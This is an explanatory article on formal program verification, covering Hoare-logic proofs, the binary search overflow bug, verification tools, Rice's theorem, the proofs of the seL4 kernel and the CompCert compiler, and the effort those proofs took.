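# Formal verification of large software systems: what it can rule out, what it costs and where it stops

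## What does it mean to prove a program correct?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written requirement on every input and in every execution that the requirement covers. A test runs the program on one chosen case and compares the result with the expected one, whereas a proof treats the program text as a mathematical object and establishes facts about all the cases at once, as a theorem in geometry covers every right-angled triangle.

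The idea of proving a program correct is almost as old as the stored-program computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, names three founding texts: Alan Turing's "Checking a large routine" of 1949, Robert Floyd's "Assigning meanings to programs" of 1967, and a 1969 article by C. A. R. Hoare that introduced the notation still used for program proofs. For a long time people wrote these proofs by hand, and only for small programs. Since the 2000s researchers have used computers to build and check proofs about complete working systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert.

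Every proof that a program is correct has three parts. The first is a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. The second is a formal model, a mathematical description of the program and often of the machine and environment it runs in. The third is an argument that the model satisfies the specification, in steps small enough for a computer to check.

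The model behind a proof is easy to overlook because program text already looks like a mathematical object. In Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's essay *Model Checking*, Sifakis points out that engineers can turn a hardware design into an exact logical model fairly directly. For software, somebody must first define what each construct of the programming language does, and languages such as C and Java need clarification and extra assumptions before that is possible. A computer check of the proof covers only the argument, so if the model differs from the real machine, even a correctly proved theorem may not hold for that machine.

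### A division routine, proved step by step

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) worked through a routine that uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the variables hold non-negative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) starts at (17, 0) and moves through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3). The loop stops there because 2 is less than 5, and the result is correct because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2.

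To state what the routine should do in general, modern authors write a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. Here C is a piece of program, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The triple means: if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For the division routine the triple is

{true} C {x = r + y×q and r < y}

The precondition "true" places no demand on the inputs. Three rules are enough for most of the proof.

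- Assignment: {Q with e in place of v} v := e {Q}. Anything that should hold of v after the assignment must hold of the expression e before it.
- Sequence: from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, conclude {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.
- Loop: from {I and B} C {I}, conclude {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

The condition I in the loop rule is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every full pass through the loop preserves. It lets a finite argument cover a loop that may run any number of times. For this routine the invariant is x = r + y×q. Each of the pairs above satisfies it: 17 = 17 + 5×0, 17 = 12 + 5×1, and so on. The equation is briefly false during each pass, between the two assignments in the loop body.

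The proof works backwards through the program. The invariant holds after q := 0 if x = r + y×0 holds before it. That equation holds after r := x if x = x + y×0 holds at the start, which it always does. So the invariant is true when the loop begins.

Now suppose the invariant is true at the start of some pass and the loop test y ≤ r has succeeded. Working back through q := q + 1 and then r := r − y, we find that the invariant will hold at the end of the pass if x = (r − y) + y×(q + 1) holds at the start. The right-hand side multiplies out to (r − y) + y + y×q, which simplifies to r + y×q and so equals x by assumption. Because these variables cannot be negative, the cancellation (r − y) + y = r is safe only when y ≤ r, which the loop test guarantees.

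When the loop ends, the invariant still holds, and r < y because the test has failed. Together these are the postcondition. Hoare's fully formal version takes twelve lines, each citing an axiom, a lemma or a rule applied to earlier lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". A machine is well suited to checking such a proof, because checking that a line has the right form requires no understanding of division.

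Hoare acknowledged a gap in the theorem. If y is 0, the routine subtracts zero for ever, but the triple remains true because it concerns only runs that finish. To exclude the endless loop, one adds the precondition y > 0 and argues that r gets smaller on every pass and cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end.

### How a missing overflow check breaks a proof

Computer integers have a largest value. Hoare listed three things a machine might do when a calculation exceeds it: stop without a result, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to the other end of the range. The axioms behind his division proof are true in all three cases, so the proof still holds on a real machine, but some other proofs do not.

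Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* proved a version correct and tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the program was wrong all the same, and that his own version in the standard library of the Java language had contained the same bug for some nine years before it broke a user's program. The fault lies in the line that computes the middle position. As a triple, for a list of n entries numbered from 0, the claim about that line is

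{0 ≤ low ≤ high < n} mid := (low + high) / 2 {low ≤ mid ≤ high}

The assignment rule requires the proof to show that the precondition implies low ≤ (low + high)/2 ≤ high. This holds for ordinary whole numbers because the average of two numbers lies between them and rounding down cannot take it below low. The implication is false for 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to automatic solvers, gives the counterexample low = high = 2³⁰ in a list of 2³⁰ + 1 entries. The sum is 2³¹, which exceeds the largest value by one, so it wraps round to −2³¹. Half of that is a position about a billion places before the start of the list. Java stops with an error at this point, while the consequences in C are unpredictable.

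The proof cannot be completed because the statement is false. One fix is to add the missing check, low + high ≤ 2³¹ − 1, to the precondition, so callers must ensure it. A better fix is to rewrite the line as low + (high − low)/2. The difference high − low lies between 0 and high, and adding half of it to low cannot give more than high, so no intermediate value overflows. Current tools detect the original mistake automatically. For example, SBV, a verification library for Haskell, reports an addition overflow when given the old formula.

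Bentley's reasoning was sound for mathematical integers, but they were the wrong model of the program's arithmetic. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) had already described the remedy, which is to state exactly which properties of the arithmetic a proof relies on. One of his examples was a division routine that doubles the divisor until it exceeds the dividend a, so he noted that the proof needs exact arithmetic from 0 up to 2a. Bloch concluded, more cautiously, that programmers must test a program even after proving it correct. His own repair for C illustrates the point. A reader noticed that it added two signed numbers before converting them, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if that addition overflows.

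### What testing leaves open

Tests had missed the bug as well, because nobody imagined lists of a billion entries when Bentley wrote. More tests would have helped only if somebody had thought to try such a list, and testing every possible input is seldom feasible. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each running a billion tests a second, would need roughly eleven trillion years to test them all.

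Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at the speeds of the time would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that runs a billion tests a second could now finish in about seven months, but programs also handle larger numbers now. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". This is true of any program with too many inputs to try them all, although a tester who knows the code can choose far better cases than random selection would.

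Programmers often measure tests by the share of the code they execute, but tests can execute every line and still miss errors. *seL4*, a paper on the proof of the seL4 kernel, gives a one-line program that computes x/y if x < y, and y/x otherwise. The tests x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16 both succeed, and together they execute every line and take every branch. But the inputs x = 0, y = −1 and x = −1, y = 0 each cause a division by zero.

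### What a proof can be about

The division argument showed that the routine never stops with a wrong answer, which is a safety property, and that it does stop, which is a liveness property. A safety property holds if some bad event never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite run. A liveness property holds if some good event eventually happens, and no finite run can refute it because the event might still be to come. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, trace the distinction to Leslie Lamport in 1977, and cite a later theorem of Alpern and Schneider that every property of a system's behaviour splits into a safety part and a liveness part. Invariants prove safety properties. Proving liveness requires a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot do so for ever, such as r in the division routine.

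"Safety" here is a technical term with no direct link to physical harm. A lift that never moves satisfies the safety property "the lift never moves with its doors open" but fails the liveness property "every call is eventually answered".

Many proofs establish a single property, such as the absence of a certain kind of crash. Functional correctness is much stronger. It means that the program does everything its specification says and nothing the specification forbids. For large systems, researchers usually prove it by refinement, which means showing that an abstract description of the system allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein describes the seL4 theorem as showing that the specification already contains all possible behaviours of the C code. If several results of an operation are acceptable, the specification lists them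 all and the code may produce any one.

A refinement proof often lets people prove further properties of the kernel using only the short specification, then carry the results down to the code. This works for any property that can be stated as a Hoare triple. It does not work automatically for noninterference, the property that nothing one party does or knows affects what another can observe.

All of these theorems depend on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for them to hold in practice: the specification, the models, the hardware, the proof checker and any unverified code. Security engineers use the similar term "trusted computing base" more narrowly, for the part of a system that can bypass its security. Hoare recognized the dependence on a trusted base from the start. He wrote that people could rely greatly on a program's results once its compiler and the computer's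 hardware had also been proved correct, but that the electronics might still fail.

### Four kinds of tool

In model checking, the user describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them and writes the property in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually". The tool then searches the states exhaustively and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run that leads to a violation. Clarke and colleagues describe this as "push-button" verification, and some engineers use it only for the counterexamples. The difficulty is the number of states. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten processes of ten states can have ten billion. Compact ways of representing whole sets of states have taken some examples past 10¹²⁰ states, though these systems were highly regular. People still have to write the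 model and the property and, when the search is too large for the machine, find a simpler model that still shows whether the property holds.

Automatic solvers take a logical formula and look for values that make it true. To prove a claim, a verification tool passes the solver the claim's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds in every case. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true/false assignments with specialised procedures for arithmetic and other domains. For example, a solver might be given the formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The search treats "at least 3" and "at least 5" as unrelated statements, so it tries making the first false and the second true. The arithmetic procedure finds this impossible, since a number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, and adds that fact to the formula. No assignments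 are then left to try, so the formula has no solution. In program verification, people typically write the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and the solver checks the implications between them. This is far less work than writing out a proof, as long as the formulas stay within the domains that the solver handles well.

Static analysis examines program text without running it, usually for a fixed list of errors such as overflows or accesses outside a list's bounds. It requires the least work from its users, who need not write a specification, but it relies on approximation. Suppose an analyser records only the range of each variable, and a program sets y to either 1 or −1. The analyser stores "between −1 and 1" and warns that dividing by y may be a division by zero, although y is never zero. Somebody must then sort real errors from false alarms. Other analysers reduce false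 alarms by letting some errors go undetected, so a lack of warnings does not prove that the program is free of those errors. They can still be very useful. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* reports that Microsoft found several overflow bugs in its own code by connecting the analyser PREfix to the solver Z3.

A proof assistant is a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean in which people write proofs and a computer checks every step. Proof assistants date back to Automath in 1967. Because the part that checks proofs can be small, people can accept even an enormous proof without having to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Proof assistants can express almost any property, including properties of infinite systems, but they have required far more labour than other verification methods. The seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long, which Klein judged too much for any member of the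 team to keep in their head. That labour is now shifting to machines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, describes how an AI model wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about four days, when a comparable one had taken the researcher several months by hand. A person chose each successive goal and explained the reasoning in plain language when the model got stuck.

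The boundaries between these tools are porous. Proof assistants hand routine steps to solvers, and model checkers use solvers to build their simplified models.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can take any program and any specification and always determine correctly whether the program meets the specification. Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops (the halting problem). Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) extended this result to practically every question about what programs do. In present-day terms, if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others do not, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

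To see why, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program computes squares. For any program A and input i, we can write a program T that takes a number n, runs A on i, and then returns n². T computes squares if A stops on i, and otherwise never returns anything. Applying the procedure to T would therefore tell us whether A stops on i, which would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour.

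Rice's theorem rules out a universal procedure, but not proofs about individual programs. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". In the division routine, for example, a person supplied the invariant, and the rest of the proof was straightforward. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but a finished proof can always be checked mechanically. Tools that sometimes answer "don't know", or that accept only programs supplied with proofs, are also consistent with the theorem.

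The theorem strictly applies only to idealised programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search could in principle answer any question about its behaviour. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, so for most software the finite case is no easier in practice.

Programmers can write programs with the proof in mind. The seL4 designers switched off interrupts during most kernel operations so that the proof would not have to cover interrupts at every possible moment, and they first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a language that makes changes to shared data explicit. Such decisions matter because, as Dijkstra observed, the extent to which a program can be proved correct depends critically on its internal structure as well as on what it does.

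## What has been proved about a whole kernel and a whole compiler?

The two best-known proofs about complete working systems concern the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where any bug can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the work that needs this privilege, such as switching between programs and controlling their access to memory. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs.

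The seL4 team finished its proof of functional correctness on 29 July 2009. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, an executable specification and the C code. Researchers later extended the proof to the machine code and proved that the specification enforces security.

### One system call at four levels

A program makes a system call when it needs something from the kernel. One of the simplest is yield, which a thread (a single line of execution within a program) uses to give up the rest of its turn on the processor. Suppose threads 1 and 2 have high priority, thread 3 has low priority, thread 4 is waiting for a message, and thread 1 yields.

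The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. It models the scheduler as a function that picks any thread able to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. If threads 1, 2 and 3 are able to run and thread 1 yields, the specification allows any of the three, or the idle thread, to run next.

The executable specification, which the team imported into Isabelle from the kernel's Haskell prototype, adds how the kernel chooses the next thread. The kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority, looks for the highest-priority thread that can run, and lets threads of equal priority take turns, so thread 1 goes to the back of its queue and thread 2 runs next. The C code performs the same search with arrays and pointers, and packs each thread's state into a few bits of memory. The lowest level is the machine code that the compiler GCC produces from the C.

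The team proved refinement by a technique called forward simulation, which *seL4* describes. It treats each description as a machine that moves from state to state. A relation R holds between a state σ of the upper machine and a state s of the lower one when they represent the same situation. The proof must then establish the following for every possible step:

If R(σ, s) holds and the lower machine can step from s to s′, then the upper machine can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

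If the machines start in related states, this applies to each step in turn, so the upper machine can match any run of the lower one. R relates two states only if they are equal in everything visible from outside the kernel. With a looser R, a wrong answer could count as a match.

In the example, the executable specification runs thread 2, one of the four outcomes that the abstract specification permits. If it ran thread 4, which is still waiting, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail.

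Most of the difficulty lies in showing that each step starts from a sound state. The queues and each thread's own record both record whether the thread can run, and the proof must show that the two always agree. At the C level, it must also show that every pointer in a queue leads to a genuine thread record and that the backward links match the forward ones. A stray write anywhere in the kernel could break these invariants, so the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves them, including operations unrelated to scheduling.

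The model also includes steps taken by programs running on the kernel. Such a step can change any memory the program can reach to any value, so the theorem holds even if the program is faulty or malicious.

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Proving the C code correct exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them. Most of the 160 were slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

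The result covers only what the specification describes. The abstract specification leaves out thread priorities, so it can't be used to prove that a higher-priority thread runs before a lower-priority one. Anyone who needs that guarantee must prove it from the executable specification.

### From C to machine code

The theorem about the C code assumes that GCC translates it faithfully. GCC may contain bugs, or it may implement an ambiguous passage of the C standard differently from the way the proof interprets it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), for example, includes a fix for GCC 14.2's miscompilation of seL4_Yield, the function programs use to make the yield call, on RISC-V processors.

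For the kernel itself, researchers removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct by checking its output instead, a method called translation validation. A separate set of tools proves that the finished machine code behaves as the functional correctness proof assumes the C code behaves. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's lead developers, describes this step in a 2026 article also titled *seL4*. If GCC mistranslates part of the kernel that the proof covers, the check should fail. The check relies on automatic solvers as well as proof assistants, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* rates the solvers as somewhat less trustworthy.

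### Errors that functional correctness excludes

Functional correctness rules out several common kinds of error that do not appear in the specification, because the formal model of C adds conditions that must be proved. For every pointer access, the proof must show that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. Similar conditions cover array bounds, division by zero, integer overflow and the other operations for which the C standard defines no result. The refinement proof is incomplete until every condition has been proved.

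So the verified code never follows a null pointer, divides by zero or writes past the end of an array. Attackers often use the last of these errors, a buffer overflow, to plant their own code in a system. They could not make such code run as part of the seL4 kernel, because the specification does not permit it.

The team also proved that every system call finishes, so the kernel cannot freeze during a call. A badly written program running on the kernel can still freeze.

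### What the security theorems add

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure, for example if the specification allowed any program to overwrite another's memory. Researchers therefore proved further theorems about the specification.

These theorems depend on capabilities, the tokens seL4 uses to control access. A capability identifies an object, such as a page of memory, and the holder's rights over that object. A program with no capability for an object cannot access it.

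The integrity theorem limits what a program can change. If a media player and a brake controller run on the same kernel, and the player holds no capability for writing to the controller's memory, then no system call the player makes can alter that memory. Programs can pass capabilities to one another, so lasting protection also depends on the player being unable to acquire the missing capability later. A companion theorem, authority confinement, limits how a program's rights can grow.

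Availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this depends on an unusual design in which seL4 hands all free memory to the first user program after start-up, and that program shares it out. A program that wants the kernel to create a new thread must supply the thread's memory from its own share, so its requests cannot use up another program's share.

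Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, means that a program cannot learn another's information without permission. Even if the specification has this property, refinement alone does not guarantee that the code does, as the yield example shows. The specification permits either thread 2 or thread 3 to run next. Code that ran thread 2 when a secret bit was 0 and thread 3 when it was 1 would satisfy the specification, but anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the bit. A confidentiality proof has to rule out such choices.

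Confidentiality in seL4 holds between security domains, which are groups of threads that the kernel schedules separately, but not between threads in the same domain. It covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data but not timing, so a program might still learn something about another program by measuring how long its own operations take. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), researchers at UNSW Sydney were still working in September on proofs about timing.

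All the security theorems also require a correct initial set-up. If an engineer gives the media player a capability for the brake controller's memory, the integrity theorem no longer protects that memory. For one 32-bit Arm configuration, a further proof covers the program that hands out capabilities at start-up according to a written description.

### What the proofs cover in 2026

Each theorem applies to particular configurations of the kernel, meaning a type of processor and a choice of features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with results announced since. A dash means the Foundation lists no finished proof.

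| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | proved | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64), hypervisor | proved | proved | proved in 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved, except fast path | proved | proved | sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time | proved in 2026 | – | – | – |
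| 64-bit Intel | proved, except fast path | – | – | – |

A hypervisor configuration can run guest operating systems, such as Linux, in virtual machines. The fast path is a shortcut through the kernel for the most common calls. *The seL4 verification project*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists a finished proof for machine code on RISC-V, while the Foundation's table lists one only for 32-bit Arm.

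*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the confidentiality result completes the security proofs for the 64-bit Arm version. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, did the work. Barry (2026), who works there, explained that virtual processors and floating-point units required new proof techniques. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, which may still hold one program's data after the kernel has switched to another.

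Proofcraft also proved functional correctness on RISC-V for the kernel's real-time version, MCS, which can limit each task's processor time so that urgent and less urgent tasks can safely share a machine. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes MCS as the kernel's largest new feature. According to the July 2026 release notes, the MCS proofs exposed several of the bugs fixed in that release, and the corresponding proof for AArch64 was still in progress.

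All of these theorems assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. On several cores, two system calls could overlap, and each might read data that the other had only partly changed. The simulation argument does not cover such states. The existing multicore version avoids the overlap with a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time, but no proof covers this version, and researchers at UNSW Sydney found that the lock can add around 50 per cent to the time critical operations take. Verification work now concentrates on a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and so needs no lock inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

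The bugs found in seL4 closely match the limits of its proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. This is the maintainers' own count, but they also publish serious bugs in the parts that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash, which the proof rules out in verified code, in an unverified multicore configuration with hypervisor support. In July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw in an unverified Intel configuration that let a malicious guest system and the program managing it run their own code inside the kernel.

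The same July release fixed a critical bug in verified configurations for 32-bit Arm. A program could ask the kernel to do cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped into memory, which caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the whole system. As the seL4 Foundation noted, the proof assumes that cache operations work correctly, so the theorem was still valid. The proof also leaves out assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. For version 17.0.0, later in the year, the developers audited such unproved code and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

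### The CompCert theorem

The seL4 tools check the output of a compiler for one program. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues instead proved a theorem about a compiler, CompCert, that applies to every program it compiles. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe the result in terms of a source program and the assembly code that CompCert makes from it. Writing S for the source and T for the compiled code, the theorem is:

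If CompCert compiles S to T and S has no undefined behaviour, every behaviour of T is a permitted behaviour of S.

A behaviour here is the sequence of the program's inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong. It does not include running time, so the theorem does not cover how fast the compiled code runs.

CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so CompCert is allowed to reject a program. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless, so CompCert's developers rely on testing to show that it accepts the programs people care about. The proof ensures that CompCert never silently turns a correct program into a wrong one, as long as the parts outside the proof work correctly.

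The second condition matters more in practice. If a C program reads past the end of an array, the theorem does not cover the compiled version. Someone must first show, by proof or static analysis, that the source has no such errors. Then any requirement on the program's inputs and outputs that has been proved for all the source's behaviours also holds for the compiled code.

The theorem refers to permitted behaviours because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), the compiler may call either function first. If both print a message, the source program has two permitted behaviours, and the compiled program needs to show only one of them.

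### Simulation, pass by pass

Like most compilers, CompCert works in passes, each of which makes a limited change to the program. The version published in 2009 had 14 passes and eight intermediate languages between Clight, a large subset of C, and assembly code for PowerPC processors. They fall into five stages:

- The compiler removes features specific to C. For example, it replaces the symbol + with integer or floating-point addition, and decides which variables need a place in memory.
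- It selects instructions suited to the processor, and arranges the program as a graph of simple operations on an unlimited supply of temporary variables.
- It optimises this graph, for instance by calculating constants in advance or reusing a value that the program has already computed.
- It assigns the temporary variables to the processor's small set of registers or, when these run out, to slots in memory.
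- It puts the operations in order, lays out the memory for each function call and writes the assembly instructions.

The developers formally defined every intermediate language and proved by simulation that each pass preserves the program's behaviour. Passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run one after another, so the separate proofs combine into a theorem about the complete sequence.

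The simulation runs in the opposite direction from seL4's. Each step of the program before the pass must correspond to a sequence of steps of the program after it, with the same inputs and outputs. By itself, this shows that the compiled program can behave like the source, but not that it always will. The proof therefore uses deterministic languages, in which a program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. A compiled program that can behave like the source must then always do so.

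Register allocation, the fourth stage, shows why the relation between states needs care. Consider this fragment, with a = 4:

```
x := a + 1
y := x × 2
return y
```

After the first line x is 5, and after the second y is 10. The program never reads x after the second line, so the compiler can keep x and y in the same register. An obvious relation, that every variable equals the contents of its register, would fail after the second line because the register would have to hold both 5 and 10.

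CompCert's relation applies only to live variables, those whose current value the program may still read. After the second line only y is live, so the register must hold 10, which it does. With this relation, the proof becomes a routine check of each kind of instruction. It also shows that the allocator must never let two variables share a register while both are live and hold different values.

Assigning variables to registers well is a hard search problem, and the search code is difficult to prove correct. CompCert therefore uses an unverified search and passes the result to a small verified checker. If the checker finds two conflicting variables in the same register, compilation stops with an error. A bug in the search can make CompCert fail or produce slower code, but the checker prevents a faulty assignment from reaching the finished program.

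### The parts of CompCert without a proof

CompCert's proof starts after the program text has been converted into a formal representation and ends before the executable is built. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what must be trusted without proof. Part of the front end first converts ordinary C into the form the theorem covers. Later, unproved code expands certain shorthand instructions into real ones, including those that reserve memory and copy it. The usual assembler and linker then build the executable. Compiled code must also use the same convention for passing arguments between functions as libraries built with other compilers.

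CompCert's developers wrote its verified parts in Rocq, which translates them into the language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then makes them executable. An error in either translation could mean that the theorem doesn't hold for the executable. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in the Rocq translation that has made CompCert produce wrong code, but they report that other bugs in CompCert could have done so without warning. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found far fewer faults in CompCert than in conventional ones.

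Users can rely less on the unproved parts. Engineers of a control platform for nuclear power plants compile its generated C code with CompCert and strictly avoid the language extensions that lack a proof, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&amp;C Platform* (2026). Rocq rechecks the whole correctness proof each time they build the compiler from source. CompCert has also added support for more processors, including RISC-V and AArch64, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026).

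### Size and design

seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. CompCert in 2009 consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq, but only 14 per cent of these, about 6,000 lines, defined the compiler's algorithms. Most of the rest was proof. These are "whole" systems in the sense that the proofs cover nearly all the code that does the main job. They leave out the start-up code of the kernel, parts of the compiler's front end, and everything that the designers of seL4 moved into ordinary programs.

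Both teams wrote a new program rather than verifying an existing one, and made choices that simplified the proof. The seL4 programmers gave up several common features of C, including the goto statement and calls through function pointers. They also let user programs decide how to allocate memory, so the proof only had to show that the kernel carries out those decisions safely. The CompCert team divided compilation into unusually small passes and chose techniques already standard in the early 1990s. On a small set of benchmarks, code compiled by CompCert ran on average 12 per cent slower than code from GCC at its second level of optimisation.

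## How many person-years did these proofs take?

A person-year is the work of one person for one year. Excluding a much smaller figure for writing the kernel itself, published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 31 person-years because they count different parts of the work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives the most detailed breakdown, and the other figures largely fit into it.

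| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing and writing the kernel: 2 for the Haskell prototype and 0.2 for the C code |
| 11 | The two refinement proofs: 8 from the abstract to the executable specification, 3 from there to C |
| 20.5 | The refinement proofs, plus 9 for tools and libraries and 0.5 for the formal specifications |
| 22.7 | The kernel and its proof of functional correctness |
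| 25 | The whole project, including work the team discarded |
| 31.2 | The 22.7 above, plus later proofs up to 2014 about security, machine code, start-up and the fast path |

Klein's figure of 25 person-years includes exploratory work and models that the final proof did not use. He put the kernel's own proof at about 12, which is close to the 11 in the table plus the half person-year for specifications. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of verified systems in use, gives a figure of 31.2, which equals the sum of the items in the 2014 breakdown. The seL4 researchers counted their effort week by week only for some of the later proofs, and they describe their other figures as rough, conservative estimates.

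The usual figure for the length of the proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The 200,000 lines include general libraries and proofs that tools generated. Gernot Heiser's blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) puts the handwritten part at 165,000 lines. The proof also leaves out the start-up code, so it covers only about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. As researchers added theorems, the specification and proof grew to 480,000 lines by 2014 (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, *QED at Large*, 2020) and later passed 600,000 (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*).

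### Other proofs from before AI

The next table compares seL4 with other systems that people verified without AI. The separate line counts, except seL4's, come from Heiser, and the effort figures come from Huang and colleagues. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| System | Code (lines) | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel | 8,700 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 11, or 20.5 with tools |
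| CertiKOS, a multicore kernel | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 2 |
| SeKVM, a hypervisor | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | – |
| Ironclad Apps, networked programs | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 3 |
| CompCert, a compiler | 135,000 in a single count | – | – | 6 |
| HACL*, a cryptographic library | 31,000 in a single count | – | – | under 1 |

CompCert's single count of person-years clearly includes its proofs. The developers of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, say those proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Ironclad Apps and HACL* relied on the automatic solver Z3, so people wrote fewer of the proof steps.

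These figures are too uneven to rank the projects. Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, put the CertiKOS proof at nearly 200,000 lines, about twice Heiser's figure. Huang and colleagues also list a separate person-year for an earlier version of CertiKOS. Their survey lists 105,000 lines for only 1.5 person-years for Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V, but Klein and colleagues report that the project abandoned its attempt to prove Hyper-V functionally correct and worked on a small, simplified hypervisor instead.

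Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless because it doesn't measure how much each proof establishes. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. A weak specification might require only that the result has the right length and is in ascending order, which a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy. Requiring every number in the result to come from the original list excludes that function, but still allows 1, 0, 1 to become 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to occur as often as it did in the original list. The sorting code stays the same, but the proof gets longer with each added condition. Measured by specification length, seL4 is the most complex of the four systems with separate counts, and its specification is more than three times as long as that of CertiKOS.

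### Where the time went

Finding and proving invariants took 80 per cent of the effort on the first refinement proof, or about 6.4 of the 11 person-years spent on the kernel's own proof. A group at UCLA that tried to verify a version of Unix in the 1970s also found that invariants took most of the effort. It finished 90 per cent of its specification but only 20 per cent of its proofs in five person-years.

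Klein and colleagues (2009) describe an example from the way seL4 reuses memory. Before putting a new object in a region of memory, the kernel must be sure that nothing still refers to the objects already there. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel checks only whether any other capabilities descend from the capability for that region. In simplified form, three invariants show that this check is enough:

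- If an object holds references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
- Every capability to an object in the region descends from the region's own capability.
- If object x refers to object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x.

If the region's capability has no descendants, there are no capabilities to any object in the region, so none of those objects holds a reference. Nothing refers to them either, because an object that is referred to must hold a reference leading back. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory. The check is a simple comparison of pointers, but to justify it, the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves all three conditions, along with the rest of the proof's more than 150 invariants.

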